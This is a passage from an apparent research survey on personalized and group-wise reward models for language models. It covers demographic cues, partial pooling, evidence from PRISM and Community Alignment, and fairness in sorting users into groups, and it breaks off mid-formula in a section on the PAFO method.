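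Other studies find similar errors in simulated surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models' answers depended more on demographics than real people's answers do, especially on questions linked to politics and identity. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gave models only a person's demographics and found that simulated people with the same background answered too much alike. Adding the person's own answers to other questions partly corrected this. These errors make groups look further apart, and their members more uniform, than they are. Whether or not such stereotyping is wrong in itself, a reward model trained on these answers would learn differences that don't exist.

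*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adding personal attributes to a prompt helps models predict answers when people's answers to a question vary a lot. When most people agree, the attributes can move the model away from an answer that was right for nearly everyone.

### Different cues for the same identity

The way a model learns about someone's identity also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and the study measured how each cue changed the answers.

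The type of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signalled. The changes in answers had a correlation of about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race, and about 0.98 between different races with the same type of cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

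Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models. They tested each cue for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons per cue. Names in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) produced a significant difference in only one comparison, while explicit statements of identity did so in 20. Real conversation histories, probably the most natural cue, did so in nine.

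Most of these questions had answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking, so the experiments don't measure whether groups have different preferences. But they show that naming a group in a prompt is a poor substitute for a reward model fitted to that group's comparisons. Two developers trying to serve the same group could get different behaviour because one used names and the other used labels.

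### Predicting a person or describing a population

Demographics are most useful for predicting a person's preferences when there is little better evidence. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) used language models to describe the values of 480 people in 12 countries, based on their answers to the World Values Survey. A model then used each description to predict that person's survey answers. When the description covered a question's topic, adding demographics raised accuracy only from 90.5% to 90.8%. When it left the topic out, demographics raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.4%.

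They also tried the reverse, asking a model to infer people's demographics from descriptions of their values. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain. The model was best at identifying country, which it got right for every German participant. But it got age right for only 10% of Kenyans and education for only 7.5% of Indians. The model's limitations may explain some of these errors. Still, statistical association is symmetric, so if people's values reveal little about their age or education, those attributes can't reveal much about their values.

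Demographic groups can still help describe a population, because individual variation averages out over many people. In the toxic comment example, suppose a developer's sample has nine younger people for every older one, so 61% of the sample call the comment toxic. If half the population is older, the true figure is 65%, and the developer can recover it by weighting each age group by its share of the population. The weighting helps even though knowing someone's age never changed our guess about their answer.

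Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used weights of this kind in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a study in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 language models. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. They estimated an overall score for each model and adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, using partial pooling so that small groups didn't produce extreme results. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

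A sample of mostly young people would give a misleading ranking. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference could move one of them several places. The ranks also don't show how accurately age predicts one person's choice.

Here too, the attributes worth recording depend on the subject. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts how answers are distributed within groups in different countries, starting with age and gender. Adding religion and ethnicity reduced the error by 0.199 on VITAL, a benchmark about health, but by only 0.023 on a collection of general opinion questions. Adding education made almost no further difference on either.

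Demographics are therefore worth using mainly as a first estimate of the preferences of someone who has given no feedback, and mainly on subjects closely tied to the attribute. Country may help predict what a person finds offensive, and race may help predict what they consider hate speech. Party or ideology is a better guide to political questions than age or gender. There is little evidence that demographics help with tone and politeness. Even weak group differences can matter when the aim is to represent a population, because they affect whom a developer should recruit and how much weight each group's judgements should get.

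## How much feedback from each person is needed

A group's average preferences are a reasonable first guess about a member who has given no feedback. As that person makes comparisons, their own choices become a better guide, and at some point the developer should trust those choices more than the group average. How soon this happens depends on how much the group's members differ and how much the developer learns from each comparison.

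### One taste, two sources of error

Suppose people differ in one taste, such as how much they value detail, and let w be the weight a person gives it. Within a group, w varies around the average with variance τ². A developer who uses the group's average for every member makes an expected squared error of τ², and more data from the group won't reduce it. A developer who estimates w from one person's n comparisons makes an error of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise in a single comparison. The two errors are equal when

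n = σ²/τ²

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a plausible value for σ². If two responses differ by d in detail, and a person picks the more detailed one with probability p, the comparison provides p(1 − p)d² units of information about w. The noise σ² is 1 divided by that number. With d = 1 and p close to ½, σ² is 4. If τ² is 0.25, the personal estimate becomes as good as the group's average at 4/0.25 = 16 comparisons. With six comparisons, its error is 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the group's average.

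Partial pooling beats both by combining them:

estimate = b × personal estimate + (1 − b) × group average, where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

error = 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²)

With six comparisons, b is 0.27, so the group's average still gets nearly three quarters of the weight, and the error falls to 0.18. The last two rows of this table use the median numbers of comparisons per person in PRISM and Community Alignment:

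| Comparisons | Group average | Personal estimate | Partial pooling | Weight on the person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 67 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 81% |

The threshold of 16 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the responses differ half as much, each comparison provides a quarter of the information, and the threshold rises to 64. If the same total variance comes from ten independent tastes, each taste has a variance of 0.025 and the threshold is 160. Strong disagreement lowers the threshold: when half the population has a weight of 2 and the other half −2, the personal estimate becomes more accurate than the common average after two or three comparisons. This helps explain why variational preference learning needed only two to eight answers from simulated users, who judged by sharply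 different criteria.

The same formula shows how many comparisons a group label is worth. Suppose the variance across the whole population is 0.25 and group membership accounts for 15% of it, which is realistic when the groups are countries. Knowing someone's group then reduces the error as much as about three of their own comparisons would. If the groups are the two halves of a bell curve, which account for 64% of the variance, the label is worth about 28 comparisons. But nobody records which half a person belongs to, so the developer has to use some of that person's comparisons to find out.

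A better estimate of w doesn't always lead to better predictions of what someone will choose. Suppose w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the group. Predicting that everyone will pick the more detailed response is right about 62% of the time. Only the 16% of members with a negative w usually pick the less detailed one, and many of them prefer it only slightly. Even knowing everyone's w perfectly would raise accuracy by just 2 percentage points or so. Partial pooling would raise it by about 0.7 points with 19 comparisons per person. With six, the gain would be about 0.1 points, because six comparisons rarely provide enough evidence to reverse a prediction.

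### What theory adds

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse the trade-off for whole reward models. They assume that N people make n comparisons each. A shared function turns every response into k numbers, and each person has k weights of their own, much as in LoRe. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, they prove that the reward a person loses because of estimation errors is at most about

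√( k·C/(N·n) + k/n )

where C measures how complex the set of possible reward models is. The first term depends on the total number of comparisons, N·n, and the second only on the person's own. More users can therefore improve the shared function, but they can't supply the information about one person's weights. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to √(k/n), which no method can beat in the worst case. To halve this bound, each person has to make four times as many comparisons.

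Sharing still greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose the shared function is linear, each response is described by 4,096 numbers, and k is 10. Separate models for PRISM's 1,500 participants would have about 6.1 million weights in total. With a shared function, the total is about 56,000, and everyone's comparisons help to estimate most of them. Like Kang's theorem, this result assumes that users' weights are diverse enough to reveal every part of the shared function.

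Park and colleagues also analyse a version with K groups, which assigns people to groups much as MaxMin-RLHF does. They describe a trade-off in which more groups reduce bias, because each person's group resembles them more closely, but increase variance, because there is more to estimate.

Park and colleagues' bound for groups is less informative about how much data groups need. The main term for the estimation error is proportional to kK/n, ignoring logarithms, so it falls only when each person makes more comparisons. Adding people to each group doesn't reduce it, although one would expect the error to fall because the group pools their comparisons. The whole bound is also a fourth root instead of a square root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to groups,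 so the bound is not evidence that real groups take more data to learn than individuals.

### Segments and individuals in market research

Market researchers have compared the same approaches for decades using conjoint analysis. They ask people to rate or choose between products with different combinations of attributes, then infer how much each attribute matters. Finite mixture models sort people into latent segments. The main alternative, hierarchical Bayes, assumes that tastes vary continuously and uses partial pooling to estimate each person's. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) notes in its review of the field that hierarchical Bayes can recover individual tastes from surveys too short to estimate each person's separately.

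Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, tested both on simulated consumers whose true tastes were known. Each population had 150 consumers, who rated 18 or 27 products with six attributes. Random noise made up either 5% or 35% of the variance in their ratings. The table shows the typical error in a consumer's estimated tastes:

| Method | 5% noise | 35% noise |
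|---|---|---|
| Latent segments | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Separate model for each person | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| One model for everyone | 1.14 | 1.13 |

With noisy ratings, separate models were no better than assuming that everyone had the same tastes, even though they fitted their training ratings better than any other method. They explained 81% of the variance in those ratings when only about 65% was predictable, so they had also learned much of the noise.

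Segments did better when ratings were noisy or the segments were far apart, and hierarchical Bayes did slightly better when noise was low. Averaged over all conditions, the two did not differ significantly in recovering tastes or predicting new ratings, even though the test favoured segments. The populations consisted of two or three segments whose members had similar tastes, while hierarchical Bayes wrongly assumed that tastes followed a single bell curve.

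The segment method also allowed estimates to differ within a segment. If a consumer had a 70% probability of belonging to one segment and a 30% probability of belonging to another, Andrews and colleagues averaged the two segments' tastes in those proportions. This is closer to PAL's mixtures of prototypes than to giving everyone in a group the same reward model.

The study also shows how easily a mixture model finds segments that don't exist. Andrews and colleagues created 16 populations with no segments and used the BIC to choose the number of segments in each. In 12 of the 16, they got two or more. The BIC also kept favouring more classes in the studies of European values.

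More recent results are broadly similar. Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023), in *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*, simulated 240 datasets, each with 600 people in two to four segments, and found that ordinary hierarchical Bayes was highly robust. They also describe a 2017 comparison by Voleti and colleagues on eleven real datasets. A model with segments and continuous differences within each one predicted best, and hierarchical Bayes came second on average. But in a 2004 simulation by Otter and colleagues, segments did better when each person supplied very little data, as is usual with feedback on AI responses.

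*Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) finds that latent classes predicted new transport choices better than standard continuous models did, but this is little support for the idea that people fall into a handful of types. One of its models had 2,048 classes, formed by combining a few possible values for each taste, and that many classes can approximate a continuous spread of almost any shape.

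Goeken and colleagues cite two reviews of real surveys in which predictions stopped improving after about 15 choices per person, and sometimes got worse, because people lost interest or started taking shortcuts. So a developer can't count on getting 60 careful comparisons from a new user in one sitting. Conjoint researchers also know which attributes they are varying, whereas two chatbot answers can differ in many ways that nobody has listed.

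### Removing the personal part of a reward model

Three studies from 2026 test how much individual feedback adds for real people judging AI responses. The most direct is the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues call Reward Basis Decomposition. It extends LoRe by splitting a person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u belongs to person u. Training penalizes large values of δ_u, which pulls each person towards the population, as partial pooling does. After training, we can set every δ_u to zero and see how much accuracy falls.

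On Community Alignment, it hardly changed. The penalty doesn't explain this, because Eldagla and colleagues got the same result with a range of penalty strengths, including zero. On PRISM too, a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices about as well as a random other participant's weights did. In a synthetic population with strong individual differences, using each person's own weights instead of someone else's raised accuracy by about 40 points.

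Eldagla and colleagues also adapted the model to 60 new people from Community Alignment. They kept V and w̄ fixed and fitted only δ_u, using between 5 and 50 pairs from each person:

| Pairs from the new person | Shared part only | With personal part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

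Ideal partial pooling should not make predictions worse on average, because it gives no weight to a person's data when the data are too noisy to help. These losses suggest that the method gave too much weight to a few noisy choices, although two of the four losses are no larger than the variation between runs.

A lack of feedback from each person probably doesn't explain the Community Alignment result. The 200 people in the main analysis had a median of 225 pairs each, presumably because one choice among four responses yields three pairs. In the single-taste example, that much feedback would raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. Either these people differed less than the people in the example, or they differed in ways that the model's frozen descriptions of responses did not capture.

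The method needed just 15 comparisons per person to find the opposed groups planted in PRISM, but finding subtler differences would take more. Even in the synthetic population, it confused about half of the users with someone else, so it could miss weak individual tastes.

Eldagla and colleagues also report a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them, and the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model without personalization. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures.

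After this correction, LoRe overfit as the separate models did in the conjoint study. On Community Alignment, it ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of held-out pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition ordered 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs correctly. Because of the bug, LoRe's published results can't be used as evidence for the idea of shared components with personal weights, though the bug doesn't refute that idea.

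### Stable tastes that are hard to use

People can want different things even when accuracy doesn't improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable individual differences in PRISM, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants. They measured 12 features of each response, including length, lists, and the language of refusals, and estimated how each feature affected a person's ratings. They compared responses to the same prompt to avoid confusing a person's tastes with the subjects that person chose to discuss.

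Response length had the strongest association with ratings. Its average weight was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal. Participants also had stable differences in how they weighted four other features, including refusals and lists.

Yet the data showed very little about any one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights twice, from random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.02. When they simulated people with stable differences of the size they had found, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. Real differences across a population can therefore be almost impossible to measure in one person from six conversations.

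The simulated figure gives a rough estimate of how much data would be enough. A correlation of 0.044 between halves of about three conversations each implies that σ²/τ² is 3 × (1/0.044 − 1), or about 65. Under these assumptions, a personal estimate of the weight on length would be as good as the population's average after about 65 conversations, more than ten times the PRISM median. A method that gives more weight to the most informative conversations would probably need fewer.

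People's tastes also changed from one conversation to the next. For most features, this variation was at least as large as the stable differences between people. Ten comparisons from one conversation may only show what the person wanted that day, so a developer learns more from ten comparisons spread over ten conversations.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict how each person would rank responses in a conversation they had held back. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. These are the changes from adding further information, or from using a more flexible pooled model:

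| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add their liking for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights on the 12 features | −0.02 |
| Train on people with similar stated priorities | −0.11 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

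Written comments were the only type of personal information for which the 95% interval for the gain lay above zero, and that interval isn't adjusted for the number of options tested. The more flexible pooled model, by contrast, gave a clear gain, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.52 points. This may be partly because people's preferences depend on the question. For example, length mattered more when the prompt was long, and a flexible model can learn this from everyone's data.

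Personal weights made the predicted ratings slightly more accurate but didn't improve the rankings. This fits the single-taste example, in which learning that someone cares a little less about detail than average rarely changes which response they prefer.

The comments suggest a way to learn about individuals from less feedback. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Participants' slider ratings of how much they valued factuality, creativity and other general qualities did not predict this. One request for a shorter answer may therefore be as informative as many comparisons. The software that searched for these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the gain of 0.13 points may understate what comments could add.

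### Two years later, with the same people

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference when they talk to a personalized model. In their study, 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries each had four rounds of conversation with four models, without knowing which was which. One model was tuned with P-DPO on each participant's own feedback as well as everyone else's. Another was tuned on the pooled feedback alone. The other two, including a prompted model, had no PRISM tuning. All the models used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, except for some versions of the prompted model.

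| Model | Favourite first response | Rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Untuned, with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooled feedback. For first responses, people chose the personal model over the pooled one about 53% of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction). After longer conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first, but people rated the personal model 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, which was a significant difference. Participants said they would pay about ten cents more per week for the personal model.

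Response length doesn't explain this small advantage. Both tuned models wrote longer first responses than the untuned one, and people tended to prefer longer responses, but the two tuned models wrote about the same amount. Most participants also hadn't changed their minds about how they wanted AI to behave, as 92% agreed that their original description from 2023 still applied.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalize to some extent. If people who ask about religion tend to want one style and people who ask for code want another, a model can learn this from the prompts without any data on who wrote them. The pooled model would then give suitable answers to participants who returned to their old subjects.

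The experiment also casts doubt on tests with simulated users, which supply much of the evidence for personal reward models. When GPT-4o read the same conversations and predicted each participant's ranking of the models, it reversed the order of the personal and pooled models. It identified the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, whereas participants' own ratings matched their explicit first choice in 68.8%. A simulated user can reproduce large differences between models, but the gain from personal tuning was too small to measure this way.

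### What the small gains imply for groups

Short histories should affect group-wise models much less. In the single-taste example, if 300 people make 19 comparisons each, the error in the group's average is 0.25/300 + 4/5,700, or about 0.0015, so nearly all of the model's error is within-group variance.

If people belonged to large groups with opposed tastes, group-wise models should bring clear gains. For example, if 80% of people had a weight of 1 and 20% had a weight of −1, a pooled model would order about 64% of comparisons correctly, and two group models would order 73% correctly. Reward Basis Decomposition found no sign of such groups in PRISM or Community Alignment, at least on the qualities its descriptions of responses capture.

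When preferences vary continuously, splitting people into groups may not improve predictions of which response they pick at all. If w follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower and upper halves average about 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages are positive, so both group models predict that people will pick the more detailed response, as the pooled model does. The group models would still be more accurate about how strongly people prefer detail, which matters when detail conflicts with something else they value.

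Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on grouping, having found that demographics made predictions worse and that training on people with similar stated priorities didn't help. But none of the three studies fitted separate reward models to latent groups, which show up only in people's choices, so such groups could still improve predictions a little.

Average accuracy can also hide low accuracy for a small minority. If 1% of people had firmly opposite tastes, serving them perfectly would raise accuracy for that group from 27% to 73% but raise the average by less than half a percentage point. A developer who cares about such groups has to measure accuracy for them separately, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with simulated groups.

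All three studies have limits that could make personal feedback look less useful than it is. They all rely at least partly on PRISM, where each person's history is short and the responses, from 2023, were often too similar to reveal differences in values. PRISM's models also had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, so the answers could vary less in length and detail. Larger language models might make better use of the same feedback than the small ones in these experiments. Kirk and colleagues accept that prompting, in particular, probably works better with the most capable models.

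Longer histories might help, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. For people with at least five earlier conversations, adding data on how much they liked particular models raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study by 0.32 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.79. Regular users of a chatbot may have hundreds of conversations, but most of those contain no explicit comparison. Developers could use behaviour instead, such as how much a person writes to a model. In PRISM-X, however, the model that received the most attention or engagement from a person matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Because behavioural data are much noisier than comparisons, a developer would need far more of them to learn the same amount about one person.

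## Fairness in assigning people to groups

Group-wise models can improve predictions on average and still be unfair to some of the people they sort. A person might object that the developer put them in the wrong group, that the model treats them as a typical member of the right group, that the system inferred something sensitive about them, or that nobody asked them. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, collecting more data makes wrong assignments rarer but also reveals more about each person.

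### Landing in the wrong group

A developer might serve two equally large groups with opposite tastes, whose members choose in line with their own group 73% of the time. If the developer asks each new user for three comparisons and assigns them to the group that matches at least two of their choices, about 18% of people are put in the wrong group. That group's reward model orders only 27% of their later comparisons correctly, while a pooled model would order half correctly. With 19 comparisons, the PRISM median, only about 1.5% are misassigned, so the harm falls mainly on new and occasional users.

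The best reply is that the same three comparisons help far more people than they hurt, raising average accuracy from 50% to about 65%. A developer who keeps updating the assignments will correct most of the mistakes, and can use the pooled model for anyone whose group is still uncertain. This works well for regular users, but someone who visits twice a year may never give enough feedback to correct a wrong assignment.

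### A typical member of the right group

Assigning someone to the correct group can still seem unfair. Suppose a religious user wants secular advice about schooling, and the model fitted to religious users keeps bringing up faith. The user might complain that the model isn't treating them as an individual.

Judging a person by their group is not always wrong, so the simplest version of this complaint, that nobody should ever do it, is too broad. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who sees someone in a uniform and expects them to help. The child judges a stranger by their apparent group and does nothing wrong.

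Two philosophers offer narrower versions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Beeghly quotes, says we treat someone as an individual if we consider all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics about groups. Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, asks us to give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices a person has made in shaping their own life. He compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.

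Neither version rules out group information. Eidelson had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that the duty doesn't require us to give up generalizing. Members of the US Supreme Court have often objected to racial classification because it treats citizens as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class". Eidelson replies in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that the word "simply" creates a false dilemma, since we can consider both a person's race and their choices. Sometimes respect even requires considering race. If bias has distorted applicants' records, a college that ignores race will misjudge what some of them have achieved.

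These accounts give the best reply to the complaint about being treated as typical. Using a group's model for a new user who has given no feedback ignores nothing about them. Using it becomes objectionable once the user has made choices that it doesn't take into account. Partial pooling comes close to meeting Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, because it weights group statistics and personal evidence by their reliability. Eidelson's standard applies to fewer cases, because many choices, such as preferring the shorter of two recipes, hardly shape a user's life. It might apply when a user tells a chatbot that they have left their church.

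Both standards have critics. Beeghly imagines a man from an isolated sect who sees gay-rights protesters from a bus and assumes the worst of them. He may be using all the information he could reasonably have had, but he still wrongs them. A developer with biased data could also pass Lippert-Rasmussen's test this way. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, endorse Eidelson's objection that this test is a general demand for careful reasoning, which doesn't explain what is special about ignoring someone's individuality.

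Simulated group members make the problem worse. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared 3,200 people in the United States with four language models from 2023. The models answered open-ended questions as members of 16 groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. By nearly every measure, their answers were less varied than those of real group members. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three in 100 attempts. Adding randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's.

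Wang and colleagues call this flattening and attribute it to training that rewards the most likely text. Newer models may flatten groups less. But a group-wise reward model flattens a group even when real members supplied all the comparisons, because it gives each response a single score for everyone in the group.

### When knowing the group makes predictions worse

People usually accept being grouped because they expect something in return, such as a more accurate prediction. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) turns this expectation into two tests. The first, rationality, is that each group should do at least as well with a model that uses group attributes as with a generic model that doesn't. The second, envy-freeness, is that each group should do at least as well with its own predictions as with those meant for any other group.

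Their opening example is a model that screens for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex reduced its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but two groups did worse:

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
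| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

The losses are only one or two extra mistakes among the young men and about three among the older women. Still, the example shows that the average can improve while results for some groups get worse.

A common cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose young men and old women have a disease, while young women and old men don't. A model that adds one amount to the risk for being young and another for being female can classify the young men and old women correctly. But then it adds both amounts for young women, so it wrongly predicts that they all have the disease. In a version of this example with 101 people, Suriyakumar and colleagues show that using age and sex reduces total errors from 50 to 24. All 24 errors are on young women, for whom the generic model made none.

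In four of six clinical datasets, a standard model failed at least one of the tests for some group when performance was measured by error rate. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, so some of these failures may be due to chance. Fitting a separate model to each group, as group-wise reward modelling does, removed all the failures in one dataset, but in another it raised the error rate by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. In a study of 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury, the error rate for men whose race was listed as "other" would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

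Something similar happens with human judgements of text. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike. They then trained models on the answers of particular demographic groups. A model trained on a group's answers usually predicted that group no better than models trained on other groups did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group's answers the model was trained on.

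Developers of group-wise reward models could run both tests on held-out comparisons. If a group does better with the pooled reward model, it should get that model, as Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend for clinical models. However, if two reward models disagree on 15% of comparisons, it takes about 640 comparisons from a group to distinguish a three-percentage-point difference in accuracy from chance. Small groups, which are at the greatest risk, are therefore the hardest to check.

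### Inferring a sensitive trait

Latent groups can reveal things that people chose not to disclose. For instance, the clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found among Americans largely separated conservatives from liberals. A developer who stores a person's cluster label is in effect storing a guess about that person's politics. An employer or government that obtained the label could use it against that person.

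One reply is that a group label reveals much less about a person than an individual model does. With eight groups, a label carries at most three bits of information, whereas a per-user model may store thousands of numbers or a written account of someone's values. Sorensen and colleagues give privacy as one reason for clustering people. Also, not all clusters follow sensitive traits. In the same work, the clusters for the safety of chatbot conversations cut across every demographic group, so learning someone's cluster would reveal almost nothing about their age or race. Before using the groups, a developer can measure this risk by checking how well the labels predict traits that volunteers have disclosed.

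This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because three bits are more than enough to record someone's politics. Protecting privacy by using less information also conflicts with the duty to treat people as individuals, since Lippert-Rasmussen's standard favours using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A developer can reduce the conflict by asking people to volunteer information instead of inferring it.

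### Having no say

A person may accept that their group assignment is accurate and harmless but object that nobody consulted them. Munch and Knudsen distinguish groups through which people act, such as a committee, from social categories, such as women or Black people. Unlike a committee, a social category can't form intentions or make decisions, although it affects how other people treat its members. Latent groups are even less like committees, because their members don't know one another, may not know that the group exists, and can't dispute what its reward model attributes to them.

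This objection applies most strongly to simulated members, because a language model gives opinions on the group's behalf. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders asked to imitate the group. On the question of what life is like for the group in American society, answers in the role of a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 tests. The same was true in 18 tests for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. One model's answer about immigration, in the role of someone with impaired vision, began with a remark that it couldn't see the border. The researchers suggest this happens because text that names a group is often written by outsiders.

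The researchers also explain why misportrayal matters to people whom others have long spoken for. For example, caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. But the researchers did not find misportrayal when the models judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote them more positively. Those tasks are closer to comparing AI responses, so misportrayal may be a smaller problem for reward models than for simulated interviews.

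The best reply is that users of a pooled model have no say either. They get the majority's preferences without being asked, while a group-wise model at least reflects the preferences of people like them. Even so, people seem to care how a system learns about them. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues favoured methods that ask people for their preferences over those that infer them from demographics or chat history.

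### Redrawing the groups

Someone has to decide where one group ends and another begins, and this decision can change which model counts as fair. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains a language model to raise the average reward of the worst-off group. Suppose a developer is choosing between policies P and Q for a population made up of A, B1 and B2, where B1 is three times as large as B2. The table shows the average satisfaction of each group:

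| Policy | A | B1 | B2 | Worst-off group, B1 and B2 merged | Worst-off group, B1 and B2 separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5375 | 0.5 |

If the developer treats B1 and B2 as one group, its average is (3 × 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.575 under P and 0.5375 under Q, so the rule picks P. If the developer separates them, the rule picks Q, because B2 gets only 0.2 under P. The result changes even though nobody's preferences have, because the merged group's average hides the people in B2, much as a pooled model's average hides a minority.

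A guarantee for the worst-off group therefore protects only groups that someone has defined or an algorithm has found. A group like B2 could easily go unnoticed inside a catch-all category such as "other".

If the developer keeps dividing until every person is their own group, the person who appears worst off will mostly be whoever had the worst luck in the data. Suppose 1,500 people are each satisfied with 60% of responses, and the developer has 19 judgements from each. We would expect about one person to be satisfied with no more than 4 of their 19 responses by chance alone. A policy that focused on this person would be responding to noise. The groups have to be small enough to reveal people like those in B2, but large enough to measure.

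### Unusual tastes under individual models

Per-user reward models avoid group boundaries, but they can still treat people unequally. Partial pooling is the best method on average, but it works against people with unusual preferences. In the earlier example with a single taste, people's weights on detail have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose one person dislikes detail and has a weight of −0.5. After six comparisons, partial pooling gives their own data 27% of the weight, so their estimate averages about +0.23 and usually indicates that they like detail. They need more than 16 comparisons before the average estimate has the right sign, whereas the estimate for a typical person is accurate from the start.

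In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this disadvantage by simulating users with two datasets. In Personal-LLM, 100 users scored responses by weighting the scores of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% whose choices the other users agreed with least. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60% preferred an academic writing style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of three minority styles. Every user supplied 20 comparisons for training.

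Their method, Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO), tries to help minorities without hurting the majority. It starts with a per-user reward model trained on everyone, which receives a vector for each user along with a few examples of responses that the user liked. Further training on a minority's data turns copies of this model into specialists. PAFO then trains one final model on everyone's data with the loss

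loss = α × (Bradley–Terry penalty) + (1 − α) × CE(q_specialist, q_final)

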